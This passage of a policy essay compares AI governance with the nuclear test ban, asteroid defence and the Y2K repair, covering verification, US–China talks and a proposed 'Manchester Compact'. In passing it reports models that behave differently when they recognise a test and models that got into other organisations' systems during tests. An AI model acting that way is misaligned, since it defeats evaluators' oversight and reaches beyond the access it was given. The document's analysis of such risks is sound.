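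Finke's more practical lesson is about how treaties end. He surveyed agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a single country may leave. The test ban likewise lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. For AI, Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for loosening them. A country could still leave in an emergency on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. This exit may make the treaty easier to sign, but a country could also use the notice period to prepare for a race.

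### Checks that reassure also expose secrets

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, asks whether rivals could verify even a modest AI agreement. In his example, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute and promise not to carry out undeclared ones, but the agreement would not cap AI. A run of that size needs thousands of chips and a lot of power and cooling, so it is fairly hard to hide. Operators could keep tamper-evident logs. Chips might also use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing the training method.

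To be sure a run had stayed below the threshold, inspectors might also ask how many chips a site has, how the chips connect, how busy they are and what work they are doing. But the answers would reveal how quickly a country can mobilize compute, where its bottlenecks lie, and which buildings do secret work. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. Missile silos are easier to verify because they are large, stay in one place and serve one purpose. A data centre presents some of the same difficulty as a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

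Better monitoring technology may not solve the problem. The analysis that exposes a forbidden training run can also reveal a rival's plans, by combining harmless-looking logs with satellite images, power use and hiring. A country that fears this restricts what it shares. Doubts about its compliance then grow, and critics in the rival country demand still more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Daley concludes that stronger monitoring can leave less room for a deal.

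He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how critics can exploit such doubts. Setting off an underground explosion in a huge cavity did muffle it, but nobody knew how easily a cheat could dig the cavity and hide the other signs of a test. Opponents of a full ban made the assumptions most favorable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulties. A similar dispute could arise over the smallest secret training run that inspectors must be able to detect.

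Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods work against a hostile state. Daley also wants both countries to test monitoring tools jointly before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear tests and contributed to the 1996 test-ban treaty, but the work took two decades.

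The test ban avoided Daley's problem because one class of tests could be monitored without inspectors. AI has no equally convenient line between what outsiders can and can't see. A satellite can spot a data centre but can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Capability is also hard to track by measuring training compute. A kiloton was a fixed unit, but better algorithms can get the same capability from less compute, and some models improve when they use more compute to answer a question, with no new training run. A single violation could also matter more. A secret nuclear test gave the violator some data, but a secret training run could produce the system the treaty was meant to prevent, and its owners could copy it before anyone objected.

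### Whether the rivals have to be equals

Sceptics of a deal with China often argue that arms control requires parity. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, writes that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either between rough equals or after one side concluded that it could not win the competition. He finds no agreement between unequal states on a critical technology that led the stronger side to give up its overall advantage or held back the weaker side's development. He reports that China produces about 4% as much AI compute as the United States, and that estimates of the American lead in models range from six to twelve months. Some American policymakers want to extend that lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China will then accept worse terms.

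The test ban counts against the broad form of this claim. In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. They could still agree because the treaty neither reduced the American lead nor stopped the Soviet Union from trying to catch up. That fits Mahmood's narrower point that leaders do not give up their advantage. Unequal powers may be able to agree on warnings, tests or limits on release, but a cap on the most capable systems would require much more from the leading country.

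Daley adds that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to give its rival early warning of anything. Finke puts the lead at about seven months, which may be short enough to make both sides doubt that they can win outright. Trying to lengthen the lead before negotiating is risky. The Soviet Union had no bomb when it rejected the Baruch Plan, and it responded by building one.

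### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Some critics think nuclear comparisons do harm whatever lesson people draw from them. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that they are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. Gibbons points to a commission that advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire advanced AI, and to an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks the US government needs to create time to deal with AI's dangers.

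Gibbons does find one part of the comparison useful, which is that both cases show the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a powerful model. But a nuclear weapon can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of launch, while a released model does damage later, when ill-intentioned users apply it to cyberattacks or biological weapons. Nuclear history also has no equivalent to the public release of a general capability that anyone can use and improve.

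The comparison with the nuclear test ban is weaker when the danger is misuse of AI. Three governments carried out nearly all the nuclear tests before 1963 and could stop them with an order. An AI treaty would require governments to control private companies, and it could do little about models that people had already downloaded. The comparison is stronger for loss of control, if the danger comes mainly from a few developers with enormous data centres.

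Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the treaty approach altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from the fact that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are spending so much on it. A familiar objection to a treaty is that AI has uses across the whole economy. This is a good reason to doubt a treaty covering all AI, but a weaker reason to doubt a narrow rule about very large training runs, which are physical events in particular buildings.

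### US–China talks and the Manchester Compact

American and Chinese leaders are now talking about AI risk, but they have not agreed to limit AI's development. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In these talks, American officials use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. A week later, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported, and instead announced a voluntary accord with American companies.

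US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue contains no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

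When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that Monday. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

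This is closer to the US-Soviet hotline agreed in June 1963 than to the test ban treaty signed that August. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a war, and it may build some trust, but it doesn't remove any weapons.

Britain is trying to widen the talks. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

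- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Burnham is seeking the international deal before a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

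Of the four guardrails, the one on independent experts comes closest to verification. None of them limits how powerful a model anyone may train, which should make the compact easier to sign and less like an arms treaty. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the compact still needs American and Chinese support, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the US government will be hard to persuade.

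### The five conditions in the nuclear case

The answers for 1963 depend on whether the danger was fallout or nuclear war.

| Condition | Fallout from open-air tests | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| A vivid signal | Yes: sick fishermen, strontium-90 in milk and teeth | Yes: Hiroshima, then the Cuban crisis |
| A cheap remedy | Yes: move the tests underground | No: disarmament meant trusting a rival |
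| Concentrated producers | Yes: three states carried out nearly all the tests | Yes: two states held nearly all the weapons |
| Industry alternatives | Yes: weapons laboratories could keep working | No: governments saw no replacement for the bomb |
| Scientific consensus | Partly: experts disputed the harm from low doses | Partly: experts agreed on the destruction, but not on whether the weapons made war less likely |

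Governments dealt with fallout but left the arsenals to grow because the two dangers differed in the remedy and the alternative. Underground testing let the weapons laboratories carry on with their business while giving up the part that frightened people, as new refrigerants later let DuPont do. Both dangers had a vivid signal, very few producers and incomplete scientific agreement, so those conditions can't explain why governments treated them differently.

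## What asteroid defence shows about acting before a disaster

Governments limited CFCs after the ozone layer had thinned, and limited nuclear tests after fallout had made fishermen ill. Asteroids had done much less harm when governments began to act on them, and the few reports of people killed by one are disputed. Yet governments have funded searches for dangerous asteroids for three decades, and NASA has practised changing an asteroid's path. This work, which space agencies call planetary defence, is the best evidence that governments can act to prevent a rare catastrophe without deaths to prompt them. How much it should encourage people who worry about AI depends on what made asteroids easy to act on.

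### From a theory about dinosaurs to a search of the sky

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported unusually large amounts of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is much rarer in the Earth's crust than in asteroids. The team proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had struck the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight that plants need. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea, but in 1991 geologists identified a buried crater at Chicxulub, Mexico, as the likely impact site.

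Congress asked NASA to study the danger from asteroids, and in 1992 a NASA working group proposed the Spaceguard Survey, in which six telescopes would spend 25 years looking for asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Scientists thought one that size might hit the Earth once in half a million years and kill 1.5 billion people, mostly by ruining harvests. That averages 3,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year there are none. The name Spaceguard came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, in which governments start a project of that name only after an asteroid has destroyed cities in northern Italy.

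Congress did not pay for the six telescopes. In July 1994, more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and people around the world saw pictures of the dark scars, some wider than the Earth. Within days a congressional committee called on NASA to plan a search. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids a kilometre wide or larger within ten years. It met the goal a little late, around 2011, and none of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Searching was enough to rule out most of the danger people had feared, at least for now.

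NASA missed the next goal. In 2005 Congress gave it until the end of 2020 to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region. Astronomers had found only about 40% by then, and they have still found fewer than half.

In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody had detected it because it approached from the direction of the Sun. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the explosion damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured 1,500 people. The same year a United Nations committee endorsed two international bodies that its experts had been preparing for some time. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) coordinates observers and issues warnings, and the other body, a group of space agencies, plans missions to deflect an asteroid.

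NASA's remedy for the missed deadline is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. It will launch in September 2027 at the earliest, according to Borzych. NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade, its largest component, was ready. NEO Surveyor and the Rubin Observatory in Chile should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers can with current equipment.

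### Hitting an asteroid on purpose

Finding an asteroid helps only if someone can do something about it. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed DART, a 580-kilogram spacecraft, into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 151 metres wide, at 6.1 kilometres a second. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit instead of waiting years for a change in its path around the Sun. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the collision shortened that by roughly 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Debris flying backwards off the surface added to the push, much as exhaust pushes a rocket.

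The change in speed was still only about 2.7 millimetres a second. Deflection therefore depends on early warning. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second ten years before a predicted impact shifts it roughly 9,000 kilometres along its path, more than the Earth's radius. The same change made one year before shifts it a tenth as far.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the two asteroids in November 2026 to inspect the result. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. Dimorphos used to keep one face towards Didymos but now tumbles chaotically, and hundreds of previously unknown boulders are moving around the pair. The deflection was also larger than models had predicted. That was welcome in a test, but engineers would need to know why to aim a real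 deflection, and Hera's measurements over the coming months should help.

### How astronomers calculate the odds

Astronomers measure an asteroid's position against the background stars and fit an orbit to the measurements. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit. A computer generates thousands of these orbits, follows each one forward under the gravity of the Sun and planets, and counts how many end in a collision. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) did this for asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Moon in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*. Of about 10,000 simulated asteroids, 410 hit the Moon, which gives a probability of 4.1%, with a margin of 0.2 percentage points because the sample is finite. The hits formed a long, thin strip. Astronomers knew the plane of the orbit well, and most of the uncertainty was about how far along its orbit the asteroid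 would be on the day.

This explains why the odds often rise before they fall. Suppose the possible positions form a line 1.3 million kilometres long that runs across the Earth, and every position is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Further observations usually shorten the line until it no longer crosses the Earth, and the chance falls to zero. A rise in the odds is no reason to expect another rise. If the method is sound, about three in every hundred asteroids that reach 3% will hit.

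The public sees a simpler rating, the Torino scale, which the astronomer Richard Binzel devised in the 1990s. It combines the probability of an impact with the asteroid's estimated size, and a rating scale for AI would need equivalents of both. The scale runs from 0, for no meaningful danger, to 10, for a certain collision that would devastate the planet. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of an impact that could destroy a local area, and level 4 means the same chance of regional devastation. Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide, briefly reached level 4 in 2004, with a 2.7% chance of impact. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for early images of the next asteroid to rise above level 1, reports that only one other besides Apophis had done so before 2024.

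### The asteroid that reached 3%

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. The first calculations put its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 at about 1 in 2,000. By 30 December it was at level 1 on the Torino hazard scale, which asteroids reach two or three times a year. The odds normally drop within days, but these kept climbing and passed 1% in late January, which put the asteroid at level 3.

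On 29 January the warning network notified the United Nations space office and the mission-planning group. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's likely width at 40 to 90 metres. Any impact would be somewhere along a corridor from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The network added that the chance of impact might reach a few tens of percent by April but would more likely fall back below 1%.

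The network had already agreed to issue a warning for any object wider than about ten metres with odds above 1%, so officials did not have to debate whether the danger deserved one. That rule was useful in a difficult month. Borzych reports that wildfires had destroyed the homes of 150 staff at the NASA laboratory that calculates the odds and forced it to shut down a server, and that officials in the week-old Trump administration did not yet know the notification procedures. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents had no comparable public threshold by mid-November.

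Asteroid 2024 YR4 was fading as it moved away, so observers needed ever larger telescopes, and bright moonlight prevented observations for a week in February 2025. On 18 February, NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1%, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The European estimate peaked at 2.8%. The next day, new observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the odds, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. By 24 February, the odds had fallen to 0.004%. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, count 504 observations from 63 observing stations in less than six months.

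For another year, the asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. In February 2026, astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to find it again when no other telescope could see it. NASA (2026) now expects it to miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres.

The system worked, but governments never had to make the hardest decision. The asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, and ground-based telescopes would not be able to see it again until 2028, which is too late to start preparing a deflection mission, according to *2024 YR4*. If the odds of an impact had been 20% when it faded, governments might have had to start building a spacecraft that they would probably not need, although the Webb observations might have shortened the wait. They would also have had to agree on who was in charge, since a push that was too weak could have moved the impact from one country on the corridor to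 another.

### Natural dangers and manufactured ones

People can estimate natural dangers from a long record. Craters show how often large asteroids have hit, and humanity's survival puts a rough upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. Our species has existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping it out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall made a formal version of this argument in 2019. The argument can't put a limit on the risk from AI, because nobody has lived alongside advanced AI for even one century.

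The supply of large asteroids also barely changes over a human lifetime, so each discovery leaves fewer to find. Once astronomers have worked out an asteroid's orbit, they can usually rule out an impact for decades. AI developers, by contrast, keep producing new models, and a reassuring test of one model is weak evidence that its successor is safe. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem astronomers don't have when they observe asteroids. A laboratory may also have to build a dangerous capability before it can study it.

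The contrast is weaker once people can move asteroids, because a natural danger can become partly man-made when people gain control over it. In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. They thought misuse of the technology might be a bigger danger than the natural impacts it was meant to prevent. DART is far too weak to make that an urgent worry.

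Agreement on the physics also helped. The three centres that calculate impact odds work independently, and their first figures for 2024 YR4 were within 20% of one another. AI researchers have no shared method for calculating the chance of losing control of a model, and their estimates differ enormously.

### How little anyone had to give up

The missed 2020 deadline for finding 140-metre asteroids suggests that agreed physics and shrinking uncertainty are not enough to ensure timely action. The search had both, and it had no opponents, whereas DuPont lobbied against limits on CFCs for about a decade. The search still fell badly behind, largely because it needed a new space telescope and Congress set the deadline long before providing enough money to build one. The search for kilometre-wide asteroids had succeeded with fairly modest telescopes on the ground. Legislators also had some reason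 to care less about smaller asteroids, which threaten a region rather than the whole world. But if a project that harmed nobody's business could slip by well over a decade for lack of money, people should expect more trouble when the remedy takes something away from powerful firms and governments.

Planetary defence barely counts as mobilization, because taxpayers fund it through a small part of NASA's budget and nobody else has to give anything up. Some AI policies also require little sacrifice. Governments can test models, agree on a threshold for warnings and set up a channel to send them without preventing a company from selling anything, and they have started to do some of this. The asteroid precedent is a good reason to expect more of these measures, but it is weak evidence that governments would halt a training run, because no government has ever had to give up a valuable technology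 to be safer from asteroids.

A larger danger should justify a larger sacrifice, and defenders of the comparison could point out that many experts think AI is far more likely than an asteroid to cause a catastrophe. But the asteroid record can't show whether governments would make that sacrifice. The highest impact odds they have faced were about 3%, for an object that might have destroyed a city. Those odds lasted a few days, and responding to them took mainly telescope time.

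### The five conditions in the asteroid case

Searching for asteroids and deflecting one make different demands.

| Condition | Searching for asteroids | Deflecting one on course to hit |
|---|---|---|
| A vivid signal | Yes, from 1994: the scars on Jupiter, later Chelyabinsk | Yes: a date and a map of the places at risk |
| A cheap remedy | Yes for the largest; partly for those of 140 metres | Partly: one successful test, and only with years of warning |
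| Concentrated producers | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Industry alternatives | Does not apply: no firm stands to lose | Does not apply |
| Scientific consensus | Yes | Yes on the orbit; partly on how an asteroid would respond to a push |

The two conditions that don't apply to asteroid defence determine whether an industry will fight a remedy and whether governments can make it comply. The ozone and nuclear cases are therefore better guides to the politics of restraining AI companies.

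## What the Y2K repair effort shows about fixing a known fault by a deadline

The Y2K repair required nearly every organisation that owned a computer to check its own systems before the end of 1999, mostly at its own expense, whereas a few governments can pay for an asteroid search. The date change caused few serious failures because enough organisations did the work or were lucky. Some people take this as proof that societies can manage the dangers of technology they depend on, while others remember it as an expensive false alarm.

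### A fault that anyone could understand

Suppose a program stores each year as two digits and uses them to work out people's ages. In 1999 it subtracts 50 from 99 and correctly gives the age of someone born in 1950 as 49. In 2000 it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. The historian Zachary Loeb gives this example in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) and explains that it was next to impossible to predict whether a particular system would carry on as normal, fill its records with wrong figures, or stop working.

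Programmers left the century out of dates because memory was expensive in the 1960s and a punched card had only 80 columns. They also assumed that somebody would replace their programs long before 2000. American data standards allowed two-digit years, so programmers kept using them after memory became cheap.

In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about two-digit years, and in 1979 he warned that programs might fail in 2000, but few people acted. Capers Jones, who worked at IBM, says in Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history* that he paid little attention until the 1990s because software had other date problems.

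Some Y2K failures occurred years before 2000. In 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her records gave her year of birth as "88". Martyn Thomas, who led international Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, recounts this case in *What Really Happened in Y2K* (2017). He also cites a 1995 British survey in which 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with only 15% of senior managers, who controlled the budgets.

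### How auditors, insurers and regulators got managers to act

By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients to get assurances that their essential systems would work through 2000. Without those assurances, auditors might not be able to approve accounts that assumed the company would stay in business. That December the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, offered insurers clauses excluding Y2K losses (Business Insurance, *ISO giving insurers options for covering year 2000 risks*, 1997). Within a year more than 40 states had let insurers exclude these losses from business interruption cover (ESJ, *Insurance May Leave Companies Y2K-Exposed*, 1998), so a company that skipped the repairs could no longer count on its insurer to pay for the consequences.

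The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, made companies tell their investors about Y2K. In early 1997 only 10% of annual reports contained the phrase "Year 2000". After SEC staff issued guidance and then tightened it, 70% did. The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) went further, asking for each company's readiness, costs, risks and backup plans. It told companies to judge how serious their problem was before allowing for any repairs, so few could claim they had nothing to report. The SEC's chairman then wrote to executives at more than 9,000 listed companies. SEC staff who read 1,023 companies' filings found many short on detail. Disclosure does not fix a fault, but an executive who has to sign a statement about a problem will usually ask somebody about it first.

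Fear of lawsuits pushed companies to make repairs, but it also discouraged them from telling one another what they had found. Congress's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) addressed this by limiting plaintiffs' use of a company's readiness statements against it. Anyone suing over a false statement generally had to show that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless about the truth. The act also let competitors work together on repairs until July 2001 without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices or divide up markets.

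Governments appointed coordinators fairly late. President Clinton created a council under John Koskinen in February 1998. It set up more than 20 working groups of federal agencies and trade associations. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting that December, and Koskinen thought half of them probably didn't know why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had a serious programme.

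### What failed before and after the date

Owners could test a system by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and no one could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator tried it in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. British officials discovered that the Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. The fault also caused disruption before 2000, because many systems work with future dates. In the last days of 1999, card machines across Britain rejected valid cards because they checked dates four working days in advance.

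Most failures after the date change were small. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware, and $50 million in American Medicare payments arrived a day late. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed these among hundreds of incidents in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), but warned that it could not verify each one or be sure that Y2K caused it.

Two failures were more serious. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards it received only a trickle of data from five satellites. In Britain, a program used at nine hospitals began getting pregnant women's dates of birth wrong in January 2000, and more than 150 women received incorrect results from Down's syndrome screening. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health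 visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

### Whether the work was necessary

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and the rest only when they failed. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, as companies began using 2000 dates in their accounts, which implied about twice as many failures in 2000. Quiggin says that because reportedly no critical system had failed in 1999, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

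His other evidence is that countries that did much less also avoided major disruption. Italy's official Y2K body, for example, first met in February 1999. Sceptics also cite South Korea and Russia, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*.

Defenders of the effort reply that these countries did more than critics think, and had more trouble. One estimate of Y2K spending per telephone line, a rough stand-in for the number of computers, was $97 in Italy and $195 in the United States. Italy therefore spent about half as much, which is still a substantial amount. The gap over the whole effort was probably wider, because the estimate seems to cover only 1999, when the United States had already done much of its work. The trouble included a court in Bari losing its data for 1999 and a South Korean court summoning 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. The CFO's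 *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that Russia and many poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong.

Late starters also benefited from the work of those who started earlier. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a small UN-backed body that passed information between countries, reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but fell to a few pennies as automated tools improved. Early testers had learned which kinds of equipment were at risk. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait and copy them, as Italy did. Waiting might have been sensible for a single country, but if every country had waited, there would have been nothing to copy.

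Quiggin's forecast from 1999 is weaker than it looks, because many of the systems that came through that year had already been repaired. Most companies had also aimed to finish by December 1998, so changing plans in 1999 would have saved them little money. His argument is stronger for the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. In late 1998 experts expected 2–3% of them to fail, but by late 1999 the estimate was 0.001%. Repairs to payroll, billing and safety systems look well justified, since owners had seen such systems fail in tests, but the case for checking every minor device is much weaker. Quiggin complains that no government carried out a serious evaluation afterwards, which is one reason the dispute continues.

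He also explains well why organisations did so much. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for being right and would be blamed if anything broke, while one who argued for repairing everything was safe either way. The threat of lawsuits strengthened this incentive to repair, especially in English-speaking countries. Such incentives can lead organisations to act, though sometimes wastefully. Frontier AI developers face incentives closer to the opposite, since a company that holds back a model loses sales immediately, while much of the harm from releasing it would fall on other people.

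### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

When a deadline passes without trouble, the repair may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Koskinen argued in *What Happened to Y2K* (2000) that the quiet date change showed the work had succeeded. But sceptics had also predicted a quiet date change, so it could not settle the argument by itself.

The evidence that might have helped was hard to find. Companies had no reason to publicize their failures, and 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found some. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, blamed embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

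Opinion turned quickly, and in a 2000 survey of 1,750 IT professionals and consumers, 63% called Y2K mostly hype. Quiggin examined 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K. Most used it as an example of a needless scare or referred to the boom in equipment spending. Thomas objects that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about other dangers, such as climate change.

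People could misjudge AI safety work in the same way. The public may dismiss accurate warnings because the work prevented the harm, or safety researchers may claim credit for preventing a harm that was never going to happen. The best protection is probably to collect evidence in advance, as Chrysler did. A developer can test a model in a sealed environment without a particular safeguard, publish what happens, and then repeat the test with the safeguard in place.

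### How far Y2K can serve as a model for AI

The case for Y2K as a model is that organisations worldwide fixed a technical problem within a few years, mostly without a treaty or law ordering them to. Auditors, insurers and regulators used powers they already had. The International Y2K Cooperation Center gives two reasons why countries cooperated, and both could apply to AI: the fault threatened all of them, and fixing your own systems did little good if your suppliers' systems failed.

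But the repair effort relied on three things that AI lacks.

The first is a fixed date, because the year 2000 was going to arrive whether or not anyone was ready. Governments can set deadlines for AI, but they can also miss or move them, as the long delay in finding 140-metre asteroids shows.

AI also has no agreed fault to repair. In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published a Y2K standard with only four rules, one of which was that software must treat 2000 as a leap year. An auditor could check a system against those rules. Nobody can write comparable rules that would show a model will never escape human control.

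Y2K programmers also knew how to repair the fault. They could expand every year to four digits, or use a cheaper method called windowing, in which a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing only postponed the problem, but programmers understood how it worked and when it would stop working. AI developers have no method for correcting a model's goals that they understand nearly as well.

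Loeb draws a different lesson from Y2K. He thinks the attention paid to AI doomsday scenarios may distract people from duller dangers, such as a technical standard that seems harmless now and causes trouble in thirty years. Y2K mattered because computers had become part of the power supply, banking and telecommunications, so even people who never touched one depended on them. AI is now entering the same systems, again for the sake of efficiency. Loeb's lesson is a better use of the precedent than treating Y2K as a recipe for preventing catastrophe. Dependence on AI also matters more to loss of control than his contrast between doomsday and duller dangers suggests, because a misbehaving AI system will be much harder to switch off if banks and hospitals can't work without it.

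### The software flaws that AI found in 2026

The part of AI risk that most resembles Y2K is the growing number of security flaws that AI systems have found in ordinary software. Each is a mistake in a specific program, and a programmer can normally repair it. But finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% were marked as fixed, although some of the others may have been reported too recently for a fix to be expected.

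In the Y2K effort, the organisation that looked for the fault usually owned the system and had a reason to repair it. Anthropic, by contrast, is reporting flaws in other people's software to maintainers who may have little time or money. These maintainers also have no shared deadline. A flaw becomes urgent when an attacker discovers it, and the maintainer may not know that this has happened.

Quiggin advised "fix on failure" for most Y2K faults, which meant repairing them only after they caused problems. That approach is riskier for security flaws because attackers look for the ones that will do the most damage. Sorting flaws by importance still makes sense, as it did in 1999. Auditors and insurers could also press companies to help pay for repairs to the free software they rely on. AI can help write the repairs, much as automated tools made Y2K work cheaper, but somebody has to test them,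 or they may cause new failures, as the Pentagon's Y2K repairs did.

Clearing the backlog would leave fewer ways in for criminals and for models like the ones that got into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. It would not make any model's goals safer.

### The five conditions in the Y2K case

| Condition | The Y2K fault, by 1998 | Software flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|
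| A vivid signal | Yes: a date everyone knew, and failures in tests | Partly: specialists see the flaws, the public sees some of the attacks |
| A cheap remedy | Partly: a known repair, at a cost of about $100 billion in the United States alone | Partly: most flaws are repairable, but maintainers can't keep up |
| Concentrated producers | No: millions of owners had to act | No: many separate maintainers |
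| Industry alternatives | Yes: suppliers could sell repaired or new systems | Yes: the repaired program does the same job |
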